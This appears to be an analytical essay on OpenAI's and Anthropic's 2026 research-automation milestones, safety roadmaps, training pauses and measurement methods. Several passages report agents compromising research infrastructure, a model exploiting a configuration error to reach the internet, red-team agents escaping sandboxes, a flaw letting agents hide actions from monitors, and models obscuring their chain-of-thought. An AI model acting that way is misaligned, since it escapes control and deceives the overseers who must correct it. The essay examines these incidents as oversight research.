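OpenAI also gave conflicting accounts of whether it would need the research. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, said in May 2024 that she would not call building superintelligence OpenAI's mission. Six months earlier, Altman had said that he spent half his time researching how to build it. Pachocki (2026), who now sets OpenAI's long-term goals, recalled in *An Alien Mind* that results in mid-2023 had already convinced him that people would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". He therefore expected the problem well before the company closed the team assigned to it.

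### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Under the new version, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic hopes the list will work as a "forcing function", because many of the goals require different departments to cooperate. For several goals, it also stated how confident it was of success, which OpenAI didn't do for its research milestones.

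The table shows the goals as they stood on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
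| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Achieved, in Anthropic's view |
| Keep training in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
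| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development, checked by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic says it achieved five of the six goals that had come due, and it finished another goal almost three months early. This is a good record, but Anthropic both set the goals and judged whether it had met them.

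The early finish was in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system with outsiders it rewards for getting past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It made 24 comparisons, using eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. The goal had also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic didn't mention them when it reported the result.

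The policy goal was easier to meet because it required only "ambitious" proposals. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, asking developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in external evaluators. It decided in July that this met the goal, and set no new policy goals until October.

In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock research environment by four and a half months to put the resources into its company-wide security improvements. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". This is one of the few published cases of a lab judging a project by whether it could be ready in time, given the lab's forecast for powerful AI. But by October, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it may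 have been too pessimistic in May.

Anthropic did worst on its alignment goal. It had promised to check its training data and models against Claude's Constitution, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed, the company had high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the rest. Interpretability did become an important part of its assessments, but the company tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data because those checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

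Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible, but Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. It set no dated replacement while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful. The one commitment it retained was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Until July, the 90 days started when the document changed internally, which could be much earlier than deployment.

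Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the Roadmap contains "public goals" but no commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out. It also records every change, so outsiders can see that the alignment goal disappeared, which would have been much harder to notice if the goal had been internal.

The dates also don't quite fit Anthropic's own forecast. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, first-rate research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have achieved most of the Roadmap by then. But the company-wide security improvements, which are meant to protect the models from theft and sabotage, aren't due until July. If automation comes that early, Anthropic will have its most valuable models for several months before it finishes securing them.

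### OpenAI's pause in July and August

OpenAI's safety work in the summer of 2026 responded to events. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. During this stage, a model may have both advanced abilities and access to tools, so a mistake can affect other people's computers.

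Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other work, including smaller training runs and customer products, continued during the pause. On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

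OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In a post nine days later, OpenAI reaffirmed its March 2028 date for the automated researcher and admitted that it did not know how to reach full RSI safely.

Those two statements are compatible, since a researcher working under human supervision needn't amount to full RSI. But supervision works only if people can tell what the system is doing, and on the same day Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's main method for this was becoming less reliable. The company monitors the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. It avoids training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki wrote that this was getting harder because models now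 mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to train on. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more reasoning without writing it down. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

If he is right, the March 2028 date depends partly on research into monitoring, for which OpenAI has given no date.

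### Where the computing power went

OpenAI measured how its allocation of RL GPUs changed after the restrictions of 7 August. In the following week, the number allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out roughly how large each group was. If A is the compute used for Astra-class models before the restrictions and O is the compute used for the others, then

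0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O is about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. Setting that total at 100 gives the following picture.

| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra lost more than half of its compute, but RL as a whole lost only about 2%. OpenAI said the pattern was consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to models that the restrictions didn't cover, and that staff had reported the same.

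The restriction may have worked as intended as a security measure. OpenAI wanted Astra to run only in its most secure environments, and an experiment on a weaker model carries less risk. But the restriction gave safety researchers very little extra time relative to the rest of the company. Much of what researchers learn about training on one model can help them build the next, so work towards March 2028 could continue while Astra was restricted.

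The figures cover one week and only the RL work that OpenAI analysed. The starting point was also unusual, because total RL compute had already dropped sharply after 20 July. Between then and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Some of the 59.2% may therefore have been safety testing, which would make the restriction's effect on Astra's capabilities smaller than it looks. The figures also don't show what the replacement work was for.

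OpenAI similarly wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should include what happens to compute that new controls free up. A lab that wanted a pause to help its safety researchers could reserve that compute for them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company did something related in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments before other work. OpenAI also reported that its staff's documented effort on safety and alignment grew more in absolute terms between January and September than effort in any other major research area.

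### A second pause

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. Together, these let agents escape, move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

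Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, less than 3% of the 29 months between OpenAI's announcement of its dates and March 2028. Even if each day of pause had delayed the automated researcher by a day, OpenAI would have had little reason to change a date given only as a month. The longer hold on its largest run and the work of moving to new systems would add some further delay.

In the long run, the new safeguards may delay work more than the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute being monitored. With a fixed number of machines, that leaves about 83% of them for the work. Over the 18 months from October 2026 to March 2028, the lost 17% would add up to three months of work, several times as much as the pauses. This calculation overstates the delay, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its compute in this way and will probably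 have more of it each year. But it suggests that a lab planning for 2028 should plan for permanent safeguards before occasional pauses.

### Whether to slow down

People discussed much longer delays that autumn. In September Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning limit how fast they develop their most capable models. He also warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That would be between March and September 2027, well before OpenAI's date.

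Anthropic agreed to one measure on its own, giving independent evaluators a place inside the company. As thezvi reads its prospectus, Anthropic holds that the other measures have to apply across the industry, so it wouldn't slow down alone. In the same document, Anthropic warns investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

A leading lab has a good argument for not pausing until its rivals agree to pause too. Suppose it is four months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for a year. If the rival continues at the same speed, it catches up after four months, so the pause gives the world at most four extra months and the leading lab loses its lead. A pause of a year or more would need the agreement of every lab that could catch up in that time.

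But this argument doesn't apply to every pause. OpenAI acted alone when it stopped some of its training in July and August, and it still released Astra in early September. If a lab's agents are attacking other companies, the lab can prevent further attacks by stopping the agents, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic can reasonably ask for an agreement before it slows for a year, but it wouldn't need one before stopping for two weeks to repair its systems.

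Pachocki went further than Anthropic's prospectus. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. Yet he directs OpenAI's research towards RSI, because he believes a lab can't otherwise stay at the frontier.

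His strongest argument for moving quickly was that society will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI by building more of it. The argument makes sense for a single lab that expects its rivals to continue. But if all the labs slowed down, new threats would also arrive more slowly, and there would be more time to build defences with existing models. The argument therefore supports a joint slowdown better than a race.

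Opponents of a slowdown argue that alignment researchers would learn less if they could study only weaker models. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports their argument, because it became possible only when labs built reasoning models. This is a serious objection to stopping all development for years, but a weaker one to the kind of pause OpenAI chose in August, when it continued smaller training runs and evaluations partly to study how its models behaved.

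Another objection is that computing power and training methods would keep improving during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended. The GPU figures show a mild version of this, since OpenAI's researchers soon found other uses for the compute. Opponents also argue that a slowdown would mainly burden the most careful companies and push research towards less careful ones or to other countries. Anthropic gives rivalry as a reason to act together, but a critic who doubts that any such agreement would hold would see rivalry as a reason not to attempt one.

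Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint in building capabilities from progress on safety and from evaluating the risks. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. A lab can delay a model by six months and still be no better at controlling it. OpenAI's 11 days in September produced a list of repairs because OpenAI had agents attack its defences throughout. A planner who adds three months to a schedule for safety should therefore say what the safety team will do in that time.

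### Combining a date with a condition

A lab can also decide to proceed when certain safeguards exist, without giving a date. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI's ability to improve itself as one of the tracked categories. An automated researcher could well reach the Critical level, so the March 2028 target already depends implicitly on having those safeguards.

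Conditions have a weakness that dates don't. Nobody is late if a condition remains unmet, so managers may keep putting off the work. A deadline for the safeguards deals with this, and a lab can use both. Suppose that capability researchers are ready for the final stage of training at time C, that the safeguards pass their tests at time S, and that the final stage takes r months. The milestone then arrives at

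M = max(C, S) + r

where max(C, S) is whichever of the two comes later. If C is September 2027 and r is six months, the lab reaches its milestone in March 2028, provided that the safeguards are ready by September. If they pass only in December, it gets there in June. More capability researchers can't bring that date forward, but help for the safety team can. Under this rule, a manager who cares only about the milestone still has a reason to pay for safety.

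The same manager also has a reason to make the tests easier. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders who want an automated researcher by March 2028 can therefore decide that the safeguards are good enough. Thezvi made the same complaint about Anthropic's policy, which relies on the company making a good argument that a model is safe: "They decide what is a good argument."

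Outside checks would help. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the condition for resuming training had required the reviewers to verify the repairs, OpenAI would have found it harder to meet too early.

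OpenAI's hold on its largest run in August was a partial trial of the combined approach. OpenAI delayed the run for the safeguards, as the rule requires. But it raised its safety standards during the delay, so outsiders had no earlier standard by which to judge the decision to restart.

Anthropic's safety goals are public and dated, but no training run depends on them, so it could retire its alignment goal and continue training. If finishing that goal had been a condition for its next large run, Anthropic would have had to do the remaining tests, weaken the condition in public or delay the run.

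OpenAI already combines a time limit with a condition on a much smaller scale. When its monitors issue a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alert is real. Applying the same principle to the automated researcher would mean setting a date in 2027 by which the safeguards must pass a published test, and postponing the final training if they haven't.

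## Judging whether the milestone was reached

OpenAI's research intern is the only main milestone to have come due. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post that it had reached the goal, and included many of the measurements behind the claim. A second set followed on 18 November. The measurements show that OpenAI's researchers had come to rely heavily on agents. They are much weaker evidence that the agents could do research tasks lasting a few days, which is part of the definition of the intern.

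### Inputs, activity and results

Some of OpenAI's figures measure inputs to research, such as the time agents spend running. Others measure activity, such as the number of experiments, and still others measure results, such as finished tasks and better models. The November report divided its findings similarly. The distinction matters because a company can easily buy more inputs without getting better results.

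| Measure | Kind | Figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time | Input | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | More agents running at once on work of little value |
| Median researcher's spending on agents | Input | Over $600 a day in mid-August, $2,400 in October | More expensive models |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Activity | Record high in August | More compute |
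| Success without help on tasks of 4–8 hours | Result | 13% in March, 35% in October | Researchers delegating easier tasks |
| Capability index | Result | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | More compute, or a different choice of benchmarks |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each gets close to that. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out that the figure adds up the running time of parallel agents and doesn't mean that each agent is equal to a researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

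By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae. If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day.

Spending rose even more abruptly. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase may reflect the new model's running cost. Agents' output for the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, but nobody at OpenAI has claimed that its research sped up by the same factor.

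The activity figures are a little closer to measuring research, but OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments with or without agents. KultureGeek adds that more experiments can produce more useless leads, and that OpenAI's indicators don't count reproducible discoveries or improvements that went into a model.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research a rise in activity implies. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old and applied several standard economic models, all of which gave a more than twofold gain in a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The gain can be much smaller than eightfold because output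 may grow more slowly than the amount of code. If output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code gives twice the output, and if half of the new code is padding, the gain falls to about 1.6 times.

The most direct evidence on OpenAI's overall pace is its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that the two indices use different benchmarks. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its usage figures. As agents take over the easy parts of research, the parts they can't do take up more of people's time and increasingly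 limit the whole process.

### How OpenAI estimates success

Success rates are the most relevant results for judging an intern. OpenAI obtained its September rates with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents did what researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. In its chart of progress over time, it also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

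Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a lot. Suppose agents succeed at 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a quarter of all tasks have no clear outcome. The true success rate could then be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. The classifier can also make mistakes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier that missed them would count a failure as a success.

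The estimated task lengths depend on whose working time OpenAI means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tests use the time of someone with little or no experience of the project, such as a new hire or freelancer. An expert who knows the project may be much faster. OpenAI defines the intern by reference to a skilled researcher, so its "a few days" means a harder task than "a few days" on METR's scale. The trend that seemed to fit OpenAI's September date so well therefore used an easier scale than OpenAI's definition does.

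OpenAI has also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In the November report, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing inference code, the code that runs finished models. If one task in five is monitoring and the rest are inference code, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers learn to delegate monitoring more often and it becomes half of the tasks, the rate rises to 52% even though the agents have not improved.

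Researchers may have shifted toward tasks that agents do well, which would make the success rates overstate the agents' improvement. Between January and August, monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew most, and agents are good at both. They answered 72% of technical questions successfully, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, but managed only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. However, OpenAI also found researchers delegating longer and more ambitious work. If they chose harder tasks of each length as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the improvement.

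OpenAI could largely remove this bias by giving each new model the same set of old tasks. It could also weight the results as if researchers had delegated the same mix of work every month.

### From hours to days

The text of the September post gives no success rate for tasks that would take a person a few days. The longest tasks it discusses would take four to eight hours, and the main success rates in the November report also stop at that length. One can roughly estimate the success rate for longer tasks by assuming that, as tasks get longer, the odds of success keep falling at the same rate.

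In October, agents working without help succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which is odds of 0.85 to 1. They succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, or odds of 0.54 to 1. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.63. If typical tasks in the two groups take three hours and six hours, a task of 24 working hours is two more doublings away, and its odds are

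0.54 × 0.63² ≈ 0.21

Odds of 0.21 to 1 correspond to a success rate of about 18%. The same calculation for March gives about 4%.

| Success without help | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | 24 hours (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 18% |

But OpenAI's definition allows the intern to have help, since it works "under human direction". In the September figures, people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents completed 35% of such tasks alone. If half of the October successes also needed help, the total success rate would be 70%, and if only a third did, it would be 53%. These totals are guesses because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, but they show that whether the milestone was reached could depend on how much help is allowed.

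The most detailed criticism of such success rates concerns reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's data that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long. He had already raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmarks would predict that OpenAI's models could handle tasks 33 times as long at that success rate. Similar data from Google gave a task length of nine minutes.

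Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but that depends a lot on the success rate one chooses. On the rough curve above, the length of task that agents complete half the time rose from 54 minutes in March to 141 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than the 4 to 4.5 months that AI Futures estimated from benchmarks. But the length they complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. On this evidence, agents became much better at long tasks but remained nearly as likely to fail at short ones. The 80% figures require extrapolating well below the shortest tasks in the table, though Naam found the same slow growth using month-by-month data.

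An 80% success rate without help is more than most managers would demand of an intern. An agent that succeeds at 35% of six-hour tasks saves its user 2.1 hours per task on average, minus the time spent writing instructions and checking the work. The agent is worth using if checking takes half an hour. Checking a task of several days may take much longer, because the user has to find any mistakes, and one made on the first day can spoil all the work after it.

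### A test by outsiders

METR has tested agents on a research problem with a very clear measure of success, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 recorded improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of human work, costing about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR stressed that this estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

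METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

At 16 hours per 1%, these small gains represent two and three days of human work. This is the best outside evidence that an AI model can do a well-defined research task that would take a person a few days, and both successful models were older than the ones OpenAI was using in September. The speedrun's maintainer, however, thought that many of the AI models' ideas weren't very original, though about 70% could in principle be used.

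METR defines an AI model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the model and people achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than people only below that budget. The strongest model tested had a horizon of $3,300, so it was worth using only for fairly small improvements.

### The verdict on the intern

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that "can carry out" well-defined tasks, including some that take a few days. It didn't say how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive, and whether it reached the milestone depends on both.

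| Reading | What the intern must do with tasks of a few days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Complete some of them, with as much help as it needs | Very probably met |
| Middle | Complete at least half of them, with occasional direction | Not shown |
| Strict | Complete at least 80% of them after one instruction | Almost certainly not met |

The loose reading is closest to OpenAI's words. METR's speedrun test makes it plausible even without OpenAI's evidence, and researchers who spend hundreds or thousands of dollars a day on agents have presumably had some successes with long tasks. So OpenAI's announcement was probably true as worded.

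An employer who hired an intern would expect something closer to the middle reading. OpenAI's agents may have met it, because an occasional correction from an expert can help an agent complete a task it would fail alone. For that to be true, though, the published success rates would have to fall surprisingly little as tasks grew from eight hours to 24. OpenAI also made its claim in September using success rates up to July, when its agents were weaker than in October. If they met the middle standard during the autumn, they did so after OpenAI had announced success.

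Under the strict reading, the milestone was not reached even for tasks much shorter than a few days, since agents working alone completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. OpenAI never promised to meet the strict reading, although a reader who saw only the words "automated research intern" might have expected it.

The case is stronger by the standard Pachocki gave when he announced the date, which was that the intern should meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers. In the survey on what staff would trade for their agents, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount. OpenAI also wrote that its findings matched many employees' impression that agents were speeding up research. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) cites an earlier study in which participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks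 by 40 percentage points on average. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so an impression shared across the research organisation may be weak evidence that agents speed up the people who design new methods.

Fortune (2026) called the September post an unusually granular picture of automation inside a leading AI company. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary, and it deserves credit for publishing figures that critics could use against it. The claim would have been much easier to check if the text had also given the success rate for tasks of a few days and the average amount of human help.

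### How Anthropic measures the same work

Anthropic never set a target for a research intern, but it tracks how much of its own research AI can do. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of that research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude did most of a task under supervision, which is close to what OpenAI means by an intern.

The share of work that Claude leads is a useful measure because it shows how far automation extends, whereas a success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. But the share depends on how Anthropic divides the work into tasks and weights them. Suppose people do 74 tasks a month, and Claude adds 26 minor ones that nobody would have bothered with. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 26% of the work, even though people do as much as before. Anthropic also used its own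 models to make the ratings, so an error in the models' judgement could affect both the work and its score.

METR checked Anthropic's progress in another way, working with the company's internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Its main measure was the growth of Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because its access let it include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

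METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was very unsure of this number but confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, since money also buys staff, data and compute for experiments.

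The figures suggest that Anthropic accelerated by about 1.9 times, while OpenAI's growth rate was only 17% above Epoch AI's trend. Some of this difference comes from using different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's internal figure is compared with an outside index that includes every leading company and partly covers the same period. If all the leading companies had sped up together, OpenAI could have doubled its own pace and still been close to Epoch AI's trend.

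Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's extensive redactions to METR's report in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That argument is a reasonable ground for hiding methods. It applies much less to success rates, because a competitor would learn very little from them about how to achieve the same results.

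METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has also reached conclusions that a company hadn't announced. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

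### What would settle the March 2028 claim

The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete half the time without help has been doubling every five months. If that continues, it will reach 24 working hours in about March 2028 and 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, in about January 2030. METR's benchmark trend put the 500-hour date in February 2028. The OpenAI estimates are based on only four rounded percentages and assume no human help. Faster progress would bring the dates forward, as would a definition that lets people assist. Still, the estimates suggest that in March 2028 OpenAI could have agents that can do excellent work under frequent direction but can't finish most large projects alone.

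More figures on spending and running time wouldn't resolve that case, because they would rise whether OpenAI had built an automated researcher or ran many more interns. A randomised trial could distinguish the two. OpenAI could choose 60 projects expected to take about three months each from its research plans, then randomly assign half to the new system with a supervisor and half to researchers using the agents of 2026. Outside judges who didn't know which group had produced each result would compare quality, cost and the hours people had spent. If the new system did as well with only a few hours of supervision per project, OpenAI would have a very strong claim to have reached the milestone. If supervisors spent several weeks on each project, the system would look much more like an improved intern.

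METR's expenditure horizon could serve as a test of cost. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun, a 500-hour project costs $75,000 in human labour. The best horizon in METR's first test was $3,300, so it would have to grow about 23-fold before a model could match people on a project of that size. If METR repeated the test every few months, outsiders would see well before March 2028 whether the horizon was growing fast enough. The speedrun covers only one kind of problem, so METR would need to add others, preferably some in which people disagree about what counts as progress.

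Tracing where the improvements in a released model came from would also help. OpenAI already asks its researchers who had the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one researcher said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Such interviews depend on memory and on people's willingness to share credit. An outside reviewer with access to the records could instead pick the ten most valuable improvements in a model and check who proposed each one, who ran the experiments and how often a person had to step in. If the system had carried several of them from the first question to the final result, it would be hard to deny that OpenAI had automated a good part of its research.

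The reviewer would need the right to publish the verdict and the main numbers, even if OpenAI could remove the technical details. A company can accept outside criticism of this sort, as Anthropic did when METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could compare the two. For the automated researcher, OpenAI could ask for the first such review in 2027, while there is still time to fix a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

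## When a date slips

A lab that misses its date can set a later one, weaken the definition of the milestone, report a measurement instead, stop mentioning the date, or explain what went wrong. Labs have done each of these at least partly, although it isn't always clear that they did so deliberately.

In May 2026, Anthropic openly postponed its mock high-security research environment by four and a half months and said which project would get the resources instead. Within a year of announcing its planned automated researcher, and long before the system was due, OpenAI described it in terms that were easier to satisfy. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year deadline that would have expired in mid-2027, but the company disbanded the team in 2024.

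A lab can replace a date more gradually with a measurement. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity improved over time and proposed this as a measure of the pace of AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI hasn't dropped any date in favour of this measure. A lab that did would be hard to hold to account, because perplexity can improve every few months even if nobody has automated research.

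In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Slower progress than expected should normally lead someone to push his dates back, but Pachocki also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", and OpenAI kept its March 2028 target. The Decoder suggested that he may be optimistic because GPT-5.5 could be the base for a new generation of more efficient reasoning models.

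### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The 90% milestone was therefore due by September 2025. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has made a similar but much safer prediction, that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years.

After the six months had passed, The Information asked Claude, which Amodei's company built, to grade his prediction. Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough guide, but Amodei would have been right only if the true share of all code was more than twice Claude's estimate. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, thought 90% was believable for frontend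 code, the part of a website or app that users interact with.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered a more generous reading, in which Amodei had meant only Anthropic's own code. By October 2025, after Amodei discussed the prediction with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, news outlets were reporting that Anthropic had reached 90%. The Redwood post called these reports a reasonable summary of Amodei's words but concluded that the claim was untrue.

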